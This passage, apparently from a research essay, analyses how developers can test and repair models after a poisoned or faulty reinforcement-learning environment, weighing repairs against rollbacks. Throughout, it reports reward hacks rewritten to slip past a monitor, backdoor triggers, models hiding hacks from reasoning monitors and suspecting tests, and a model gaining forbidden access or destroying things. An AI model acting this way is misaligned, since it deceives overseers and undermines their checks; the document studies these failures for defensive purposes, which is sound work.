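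Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had caught. None dropped below the threshold for a severe issue when the model had a single attempt, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic regards the second setting as unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. The setting seems more realistic for deliberate poisoning, since an attacker may have had plenty of time to choose an exploit that looks innocent.

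Zero is also the wrong target for behaviour that a clean model sometimes shows, such as the 15.6% rate of harmful output in Guo and colleagues' clean model. To tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart, with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each model needs about

n ≈ 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. Distinguishing 18% from 15.6% takes about 3,800 on each model.

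### Prompts that resemble the poisoned environment

A trial can only reveal a behaviour that has a chance to appear in it. If a share q of the test prompts contain the trigger, and the model misbehaves in a share t of those, the chance that n trials all look clean is

(1 − qt)^n

When q is 0, this equals 1 for any n, so a million prompts without the trigger provide no evidence about what the model does when the trigger is present.

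A developer who still has the poisoned environment can copy its system prompt, tools, file layout and testing software into the tests, and its subject matter is worth copying too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test.

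Test prompts therefore don't always need to match the training data exactly, but prompts that only resemble it are unreliable. In another experiment, the team trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most copies rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the training prompt, they gave it as Hitler almost every time. When the prompt instead told them to be funny while roleplaying, some copies never did this and others did it in up to 90% of answers, although their training differed only in its random seed. Telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character could also trigger the behaviour. A cue that has no effect on one copy may work on another, so a developer should repeat the search on the exact model they intend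 to release.

The best way to divide a testing budget depends on whether the test is for a planted backdoor or an accidental leftover. If a trigger works at least half the time, five trials with it have a 97% chance of exposing it, so 100,000 trials can cover 20,000 candidate triggers. If the behaviour appears in only 0.41% of cued responses, the same budget covers about 137. An attacker presumably wants a trigger that works reliably, so trying many candidates a few times each seems better for finding a planted backdoor. Running many trials on a few realistic prompts seems better for finding an accidental leftover. Neither method will find a trigger that nobody could guess, and there are about 309 million possible strings of six lower-case letters alone.

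### Brief retraining

Sampling measures how often the repaired model misbehaves now, while a relearning test measures how easily it goes back to misbehaving. The developer trains a disposable copy of the repaired model and a clean model on the same short course that teaches the exploit, then compares how soon each learns it. If the repair only suppressed the exploit, the repaired model should need less training than the clean one.

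The training can use the altered grader or recorded examples of the exploit, and the two differ in sensitivity. Under the growth equation that Beam's developers fitted to reinforcement learning, an exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts takes about nine times as long to reach half of them as one that starts at 1%. With supervised examples, each update raises the exploit's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. For a choice between the exploit and one honest action, the time to reach half is then proportional to

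2 − 1/(1 − p₀) + ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

where p₀ is the starting share. This gives 5.6 from 1% and 7.9 from 0.1%, a ratio of only 1.4, which random variation between runs could easily hide. The altered grader is therefore the more sensitive choice if the exploit still turns up now and then. Supervised examples have the advantage of working even if it never does.

Both calculations assume that only the starting share matters. If the repaired model relearns the exploit much faster than its starting share predicts, the weights probably still hold some of what the model learned from the poisoned environment.

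Countdown-Code comes close to a relearning test, although Khalifa and Khan designed it for another purpose. Their fine-tuned models would have passed an ordinary test, but reinforcement learning soon brought out the cheating in the susceptible ones. In their main model, removing the cheating examples beforehand largely prevented this. In Zhang's experiment, clean tasks and rewards were enough to strengthen a nearly silent backdoor, which suggests that the retraining need not include the exploit. But Zhang knew the trigger and could look for the change. Neither experiment involved an attempted repair, so they are evidence that further training can expose hidden traces of a behaviour, but they don't show how often repairs leave such traces.

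The experiment by Rao and colleagues with alternating good and bad financial advice showed that a relapse means little without the clean comparison. The checkpoint from step 7,000 can serve as that comparison because it never learned from the altered grader. Corrective training could slow relearning without removing anything, so the developer can give the clean checkpoint the same corrective training. That checkpoint also missed 2,000 steps of practice, and a better coder may learn any coding exploit faster, so the developer can time both models on an unrelated exploit that the altered grader never rewarded. If the repaired model is faster only at learning to hide error messages, it probably retains something from its training with the altered grader.

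If the two models learn at the same speed over several repeats, that is good evidence that no trace of that exploit remains in that kind of task. A different behaviour could still remain behind a trigger that the retraining never included.

### Inspecting the model's activations

A developer can also look for the exploit in the model's internal activations. They can use honest and dishonest rollouts from the affected model at step 9,000 to build a detector, similar to the direction Wu and Tang used to separate cheating from other rollouts, and then run it on the repaired model.

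The detector mainly helps in practice by reducing how much people have to read. Suppose the repaired model hides the error message in 0.1% of rollouts, and the detector flags 95% of those rollouts and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 rollouts it flags 5,090, of which 95 are dishonest. Someone would need to read about 160 flagged rollouts to have a 95% chance of finding a dishonest one, compared with 2,995 rollouts chosen at random. The model still has to generate over 3,000 rollouts to produce those 160.

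Inspection can also reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, internal analysis indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing this down. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, more trials of the same kind won't correct the result, but more realistic tasks might.

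If a detector finds nothing after the repair, that is only weak evidence that the behaviour is gone. The repair may have changed how the model represents the exploit, so that a detector built on the old weights no longer responds to it. One way to check is to instruct the repaired model to hide an error message and see whether the detector responds. Even a working detector covers only the behaviour it was built to find. Pawelczyk and colleagues' noise measure depends less on the behaviour, but it requires planting noise before training. A detector used as a training signal during the repair is unsuitable for testing that repair.

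### Comparison with clean reruns

A clean rerun gives the developer a direct sample of the model that the repair was meant to recover. In the running example, each rerun takes 20 or 85 units, depending on when the poison entered. One rerun is not enough because training outcomes vary by chance.

The number required follows from a simple argument about ranks. Suppose the developer trains k clean models and scores them and the repaired model on the same test. If the repair worked perfectly, the repaired model's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it comes last by luck is

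1/(k + 1)

With one rerun, that chance is 50%. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 reruns at 20 units each, for a total of 380 units, nearly four times as much as the whole planned run. A developer could use fewer reruns by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, but a handful of runs is little evidence for that assumption. Comparing several small models would make more sense, although the results might not apply to the large one.

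Reruns do not solve the problem of unknown triggers either. A repaired model that still has a backdoor will score the same as a clean model if no test prompt contains the trigger. If the starting checkpoint was already poisoned, the reruns will be poisoned too, and the repaired model will appear to match a clean one.

### OpenAI's check of its reasoning graders

Some of the best public examples of developers looking for lasting effects of faulty training involve graders that were accidentally shown a model's chain of thought. Training with such graders can teach the model to keep cheating but stop mentioning it in its chain of thought.

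In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see the reasoning during some of the training for released models. According to Redwood Research's review, the company had built a system to detect such exposure automatically and found the cases by running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts.

OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the grader's scores. A grader that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as much as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. OpenAI then measured how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and this monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. It also reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do a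 rerun for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A rerun is better evidence than a score that stays level over time, because other changes during training could offset some damage from the grader.

Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. A large effect would have shown up, but a small one might not have. The reviewers think two graders with different instructions could plausibly disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison could not rule out a 1% change caused by the reasoning. They also guess that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of those went through the affected grader and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the change would have affected 1.5 billion tokens.

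The review gives an example of damage that both checks could miss. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marks down only those. The model gradually learns to stop mentioning the goal, and the rest of its reasoning stays the same. The review calculates that this involves 150 in a million of all rollouts, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 15 in a million, so the effect is even harder to see.

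This would barely change the monitorability score, for which Guan, Wang and colleagues released code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). The score is the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of good behaviour that it correctly clears. If both are 90%, the score is 0.81. If the model then stops mentioning a type of misbehaviour that the monitor always caught, and that type made up one in 1,000 cases of misbehaviour, the score falls to 0.809.

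OpenAI had also deliberately trained models with pressure on their reasoning, to see how much it took to change that reasoning. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But a model's occasional admissions of a bad goal might change at a different speed under training, and Redwood wanted experiments on that. It put the chance that the accident suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%.

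They also suggested a more informative measurement, the average difference between the rewards given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training. A developer can apply the same idea to an altered coding grader by regrading stored patches. This estimates how strong the false signal was, which is more useful than knowing that nobody could detect its effect.

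### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic reported a larger exposure with less follow-up. A technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning rollouts. The affected rollouts came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

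Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, and considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing it down. The risk update describes no rerun without the error. It does cite a test in which researchers paraphrased the model's reasoning on mathematics problems and found that its performance did not suffer. The model was therefore unlikely to be hiding useful information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. The test would not detect anything the model left out of its written reasoning.

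Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company could have found the error with little effort, and that inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received would probably have been enough. An error in 8% of rollouts has a 99.98% chance of appearing at least once in 100 examples. But an earlier error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training. Inspecting 100 examples would have had at most a 1% chance of catching that error, and a 95% chance would have required about 30,000 examples.

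Redwood Research also proposes an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in random rollouts and measures whether the reward changes. This tests the grader directly and does not depend on anyone noticing a change in the model. A reader of the post suggested comparing the model's control over its reasoning in the three affected areas with its control in software engineering, where the error did not occur. A difference would suggest that the error affected the model, but finding none would be hard to interpret because habits learned in one environment often spread to others.

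### Google's silent shortcuts

To estimate how training affects a model's reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. It measured the model's actions as well as its reasoning. The results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. The share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

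If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common:

1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

On the same assumption, hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10% (1.26 × 63.6 / 88.8 = 0.90). The word count fell much further, perhaps because the model used fewer telltale terms even when it still discussed a hack.

In a comparable control run, the grader could not see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. Their decline in the first run was therefore probably caused by the direct pressure on the reasoning.

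After a repair, a model may appear to improve only because it reports its behaviour differently. If corrective training rewarded reasoning that looked honest, fewer mentions of hiding error messages would be weak evidence that the model hides fewer of them. The developer should examine the model's patches, for example by triggering each original fault and checking whether the program still fails.

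### Keeping the tests separate from the repair

A test loses value each time the developer uses it to choose a repair. Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs, all of which leave the exploit at a rate of 1%, and tests each on 300 tasks. Any one of them has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.99^300)^20 ≈ 63%

If the developer keeps that repair and reports its result alone, the 3/n bound no longer holds. Testing the chosen repair again on new tasks fixes this.

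Anthropic describes a more systematic arrangement that uses three separate sets of material. When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, the company builds a simple test that reproduces it, which developers can run as often as they like while they work on a fix. The training data for the fix comes from a different source. The company keeps the monitoring and audits themselves out of this work so that they can serve as the final check.

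During early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gained access it should not have had, or destroyed things to get around an obstacle. Anthropic added training environments that penalised this behaviour. It made them unlike both its tests and the settings where the problems had appeared, so that any improvement in either would have to come from something more general than memorised situations. The environments also gave no reward for completing the task, which removed an incentive to do the same things more covertly.

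For the altered grader, the developer could divide the coding projects in the same way. It would use some to supply honest fixes for the corrective training, use others to compare candidate repairs, and hold back a last group, with different testing tools, until it had chosen a repair. If the repaired model fails on that last group and the developer then revises the repair, the next final test needs new projects.

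## Weighing cost, timing and residual risk

The tests a developer can afford will rarely prove that a repaired model is clean, so the developer has to decide how much compute the remaining doubt is worth. One way to do this is to estimate the full cost of each response and choose the lowest:

cost = C + D + A + T + pH

| Term | What it covers | Measure or judge? |
|---|---|---|
| C, compute | Generating rollouts, grading them and updating the weights | Measure it from the original run's logs |
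| D, delay | The wait for a usable model | Forecast the days, then judge what each is worth |
| A, lost ability | Skills that the response removes or fails to restore | Measure the drop on skill tests, then judge how much it matters |
| T, testing | Trials, comparison runs and people's reading time | Measure it |
| p, residual probability | The chance that the poisoned behaviour remains after the response and its tests | Estimate it partly from tests, but mostly judge it |
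| H, harm | The damage the behaviour would do if it remained, including in later models trained on this one's outputs | Judge it |

Every term must be in the same unit, which in the running example is 1% of the cost of the planned 10,000-step run. If more than one behaviour might remain, each adds its own pH term. The rule can't give an exact answer, because p and H depend so much on judgement, but it can show how harmful a leftover behaviour would have to be for a rollback to be worth its cost.

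### What reinforcement learning costs

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* divides the compute term into three parts:

F_total = F_rollout + F_update + F_reward

Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate rollouts, calculate rewards and update the weights. A rollback needs compute for all three. Corrective training on ready-made good examples needs it only for the updates, which is one reason it takes so little compute.

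*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) provides some of the most detailed public measurements, listing the GPU-hours used in each stage of training Olmo 3, a family of open models. Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 95,900 GPU-hours, 71% of them to generate rollouts. The earlier stages used 1.12 million, so reinforcement learning was about 8% of the total for that model.

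The cost of grading varies widely. In one stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), calculating the rewards for 150 steps took 0.003 hours. But *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that graders may account for most of the cost if they run slow code or large test suites, as they often do in coding environments.

The share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning varies widely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put all post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, at 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%. The share is much larger for developers who start from an existing model. The main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training together. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that 85% of the compute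 for Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, went to Cursor's own reinforcement learning and other post-training.

The share of compute used for post-training and reinforcement learning appears to have risen quickly at the largest companies. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this share grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections, and the figures cover whole companies, so they don't give the share for any single model.

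The rise may be justified. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play chess and looked for the best split of a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. If large language models follow the same pattern, redoing reinforcement learning after a rollback will take up a growing share of the training budget.

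Still, a rerun that costs a lot relative to the planned run can add little to the cost of the whole project. Experiments and failed runs made up 82% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, and repeating all the reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model would have added only about 1.2% to the project's total. But reruns can also fail. Failed attempts added 46% to the cost of the reinforcement learning stage in *CantoneseLLM v2*, and at that rate a 20-unit rollback would cost 29 units. A developer repeating a setup that has already worked should lose less to failed attempts.

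The units can be converted into money by assuming a size for the example run. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this includes reinforcement learning. A GPU with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, might run at 10% of its peak. If the example run needs 10^25 operations, a tenth of Kaplan's figure, it would take about 28 million GPU-hours at that speed and cost $56 million at $2 an hour. Redoing 20 units would cost about $11 million, and redoing 85 units about $47 million.

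This calculation depends heavily on the 10% figure for GPU utilization. The research group Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining, because generating text uses GPUs less efficiently. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for a larger share of the cost than of the operations.

A delay is harder to fix with money than a shortage of compute. Lambert shows data from one day of a Microsoft AI training run, in which the median software engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns. If each step had to wait for one such rollout, redoing 2,000 steps would take 129 days. Overlapping 32 steps at a time, as Apple's system typically allows, could in principle reduce this to about four days. Extra GPUs do little to shorten a single rollout, because its turns have to happen in order.

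### Where the choice flips

Suppose a repair and its tests cost 3 units. If the poison entered at step 7,200, a rollback costs 20. Setting aside differences in delay, ability and the rollback's own testing, the extra 17 units are worth spending only if

(p_repair − p_rollback) · H > 17

If the poison entered at step 700, the rollback costs 85 and the threshold rises to 82. The chance p_rollback is not zero, because the checkpoint may not be as clean as it appears from the records.

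The harms and probabilities in this table are illustrative, as are the costs of the example run.

| Behaviour that might remain | Harm | Chance it remains after repair | After rollback | Cut in expected harm | Late entry | Early entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal habit | 10 | 50% | 5% | 4.5 | Repair | Repair |
| Hiding error messages | 200 | 25% | 5% | 40 | Roll back | Repair |
| Broad dishonesty | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 150 | Roll back | Roll back |
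| Hidden backdoor | 5,000 | 45% | 5% | 2,000 | Roll back | Roll back |

A harm of 200 units is damage worth twice the cost of the whole planned run. If a rollback lowers the chance of a residue by 20 percentage points, it becomes the better choice when the harm exceeds 85 units for late entry or 410 units for early entry. The verbal habit never justifies a rollback here, even if the repair is certain to fail, because the habit's total harm is below 17 units, which is the extra cost of a rollback for late entry.

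The backdoor has a high chance of remaining because tests say so little about it. Let q be the chance, before testing, that the repair left the behaviour in place, and d the chance that the tests would reveal it. If the tests find nothing and never raise a false alarm, the chance that it remains is

p = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If p starts at 50%, a clean result from tests that would catch the behaviour nine times out of ten reduces it to 9%, while a clean result from tests that would catch it one time in ten reduces it only to 47%. More testing is therefore worthwhile for a visible exploit, but it helps little if the developer cannot guess the trigger.

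The developer must also decide how to treat missing evidence. In its review of OpenAI's exposed reasoning, Redwood Research found the company's case very reasonable when assuming the best about gaps, somewhat weaker when relying only on the evidence provided, and not convincing at all when assuming that the company had reported selectively. For an accidental flaw, relying only on the evidence provided seems about right. If someone may have sabotaged the environment, assuming selective reporting is more suitable for any record that person could have edited.

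### Late entry from one known environment

This is the easiest case for a rollback, because the version log shows when the grader changed and the rerun costs only 20 units.

The best argument for a repair is that the exploit is visible and corrective training has removed most visible misbehaviour in experiments. The developer could use the 17 units it saved to check the other environments. Repair is the better choice if the harm is below about 85 units, as with a verbal habit, or if the version log is too unreliable to show that the checkpoint is clean.

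A developer in a hurry could also release the checkpoint from step 7,000 without redoing the 2,000 steps. Shen and colleagues found that, before performance levelled off, their chess models followed

R = R_ref + B(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where R is the score, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and B is the gain from a tenfold increase in it. R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. On this formula, stopping at step 7,000 instead of 9,000 gives up only 0.11B. Stopping at step 500, after an early entry, gives up 1.26B. The formula comes from small models and a single game, but the developer can check the loss directly by running the usual skill tests on both checkpoints.

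### Early entry across many environments

Suppose a faulty update to a shared grading library affected 40 environments from step 700 onwards. A rollback costs 85 units, and someone has to correct all 40 environments first. If each correction has a 2% chance of missing something, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. The rerun could then teach the model a new version of the same behaviour, so a rollback is less certain to work here than with a single bad environment.

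If the flaw was accidental and its effects are visible, repairing the current model seems best. The corrective training should cover all 40 formats, and the developer can save the clean start for the next model.

This plan is difficult because the behaviour has had 8,300 steps to spread, and the tests would have to cover 40 kinds of task as well as everything that resembles them. If there is any sign that someone altered the library deliberately, the developer should instead restart from step 500, because the model could have a backdoor. The developer would then leave out all 40 environments until someone had rebuilt them from trusted copies.

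The best response can also depend on how the training is structured. Lambert describes a recent approach in which developers train a separate specialist model for each subject, then train a final model to imitate them all. If all 40 environments had trained only the coding specialist, the developer could retrain that specialist and repeat the final stage. The other specialists would not need retraining, provided none of them had learned from the coding specialist's outputs.

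### Incomplete identification

A developer who has found some bad environments but suspects there are more should keep the model out of use and investigate further before starting a long rerun. The rerun should exclude any environment whose history nobody can verify.

For example, suppose that in the table's case of broad dishonesty with early entry, a rerun has a 15% chance of including another bad environment and bringing the behaviour back. A repair leaves the behaviour in place 20% of the time, so rolling back instead cuts expected harm by only 50 units, less than the 82 it costs. If 10 units of investigation lower the 15% to 5%, the cut rises to 150 units, more than the combined cost of 92, and the rollback is worth doing.

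As part of the investigation, the developer could train the clean checkpoint on the remaining environments for 500 steps, which would use 5 units, and watch for the exploit. If it appears, there is another source. Its absence would be weaker evidence that there is no other source, because a rare exploit can take thousands of steps to become common.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because the search may take a long time and leaving out every unverified environment could remove much of what the model was supposed to learn. Dampening beat retraining on image classifiers when only part of the poison was known, which gives some support for repairing straight away. A repair becomes more attractive if the exploit is simple and regular and further searching has stopped turning up new sources, though the developer should try it on a copy of the model before relying on it.

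### An affected parent model

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. There is no suggestion that Kimi K2.5 is poisoned. But if a parent model like it were, every checkpoint a developer trained from it would contain the poison, and the developer would have no clean version to roll back to.

For a serious poison, the developer should switch to a different parent and repeat its own training. In the example, this takes at least 100 units of reinforcement learning, so the threshold against a 3-unit repair is 97. The new parent may also be weaker. Kaplan describes pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. Shen and colleagues found that it also predicted how well their chess models performed after a given amount of reinforcement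 learning. The developer can therefore estimate much of the lost ability before starting the rerun, as long as it measures both parents' loss on the same text.

The new parent model's history may be just as hard to verify, so the developer could be replacing a known problem with an unknown one. The developer can reduce this risk by avoiding any parent that learned from the first one's outputs or used the same supplier's environments. If the harm is low, or if no other parent comes close in ability, a repair with restricted use makes more sense. The choice would also change if the original supplier released a verified clean version, because the developer could then keep most of its existing setup.

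A developer that trained the parent model itself can roll back further, but this takes far more compute if the poison reached pretraining. In Olmo 3, the stages before reinforcement learning took nearly 12 times as many GPU-hours as the reinforcement learning for the large reasoning model. At that ratio, repeating those stages would add about 1,170 units of compute to the 100 for reinforcement learning.

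### Responding in stages

The developer should first stop training and preserve the evidence, and can choose a response later. Many systems delete old checkpoints automatically, so someone should turn that off straight away. The developer also needs copies of the altered environment, its version log, the stored rollouts and the optimizer state.

Abdullah X's replay system records a hash of each log and model state. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Abdullah X points out that this doesn't protect against an operator who controls both the file and its recorded hash. If sabotage is possible, people with no access to the environments should hold the hashes. The developer should also stop other teams from training on the affected model's rollouts, and look for copies of the bad data in backups and caches.

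The second stage can test a cheap repair before or during a rollback. Let s be the chance that the repair passes its tests. Trying the repair first and rolling back only if it fails costs, on average,

3 + 20(1 − s)

This is below 20 whenever s is above 15%. With early entry, where the rollback costs 85, it is enough for s to be above about 3.5%. If the developer starts both at once, and the repair's results arrive when the rerun has used 5 units, the average becomes

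3 + 5s + 20(1 − s)

If the repair has even odds of working, the expected cost is 13 units for trying it first, 15.5 for starting the repair and the rerun together, and 20 for rolling back alone. Starting both adds 2.5 units compared with trying the repair first, but the rerun is already under way if the repair fails. That seems worthwhile when delay would be a serious problem. The rerun also produces a clean model to compare with the repaired one, which most repairs lack.

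These calculations hold only if passing the tests is good evidence that the repair worked. A developer who fears a hidden backdoor should roll back even if the repaired model passes, because the tests may miss it. The repaired model could still be useful in the meantime for work where its failures would do little damage.

The most thorough option is to combine the responses by rolling back, correcting the environment and adding corrective data to the new run. The added data mainly protects against another weak grader that nobody has found. Cursor describes one way to provide it, in which the training software inserts a short hint into a rollout where the model could have done better and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. The software then trains the model to give those probabilities without the hint. For the altered grader, the hint might be a reminder to fix the fault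 and leave the error message alone. Cursor used the method for habits such as coding style and communication, so we can only guess how well it would work against a poisoned environment.

### Restrictions and instructions as stopgaps

If the affected model is already in use, returning users to an earlier clean model is the safest stopgap. If there isn't one, the developer can restrict the affected model, for example by removing its tools for editing files and running commands, or by requiring a person to approve every patch. Restrictions reduce the harm from the behaviour but not the chance that it remains. If they remove 90% of the situations in which the model could hide an error message, they should remove a similar share of the harm. This estimate doesn't hold for a backdoor, because an attacker who knows the trigger will look for whatever access is left.

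Adding an instruction is faster, and OpenAI did this with the goblins. But OpenAI also published a command that starts its coding product without the goblin-suppressing instructions, for users who wanted the creatures back. This was harmless for a verbal habit, but it would be a serious weakness for a dangerous behaviour, because anyone who controlled the prompt could undo the fix. Forbidding a behaviour can also bring it out, as happened in the roleplaying experiment with GPT-4.1. An instruction is reasonable for a visible and mostly harmless habit, but the developer should test it on the affected model before relying on it.

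### Accepting a small residue

Sometimes the best response is to leave a small amount of the behaviour in place. Models that were never trained in the poisoned environment also misbehave occasionally, and removing the last traces of one accident may do less good than using the same compute on a larger problem. Redwood Research makes a similar argument in its review of OpenAI's exposed reasoning. A model can also learn misleading reasoning from an earlier model's outputs, or because rewards for its final answers affect how it reasons. Redwood considers it very plausible that these effects matter more than the small exposure did, and warns against focusing too much on the exposure.

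The break-even calculation supports this when the probability is low. If a rollback completely removed a 3% risk, like the one Redwood Research saw in the exposure, the extra 17 units would be worth it only if the harm exceeded about 570 units, and the extra 82 only if it exceeded about 2,700.

Developers can easily assume that a residue is unlikely to cause harm, but this is hard to check. A developer who has just found a bad environment has an incentive to believe that the residue is small, and an attacker will have tried to make it look small. Redwood Research judged that models were not yet capable enough for their misalignment to pose a catastrophic risk directly, but warned that similar mistakes could be fatal in later, riskier deployments. The harm from a tolerable residue might also grow too large to accept if a more capable successor learns from the model's outputs. It therefore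 seems reasonable to accept a residue only if it is accidental, visible and easy to count, and if the developer keeps the affected model's outputs out of later training.

Watching for the residue also takes compute. According to Lambert, OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20% of the inference compute it monitored. If the developer would not otherwise monitor the product, monitoring takes more compute than the extra 17 units for a late rollback once the product has used more than 85 units of inference compute, and more than the extra 82 units for an early rollback once it has used more than 410. A widely used model could pass both thresholds, so a repair that takes less compute than a rollback at first may take more in total.
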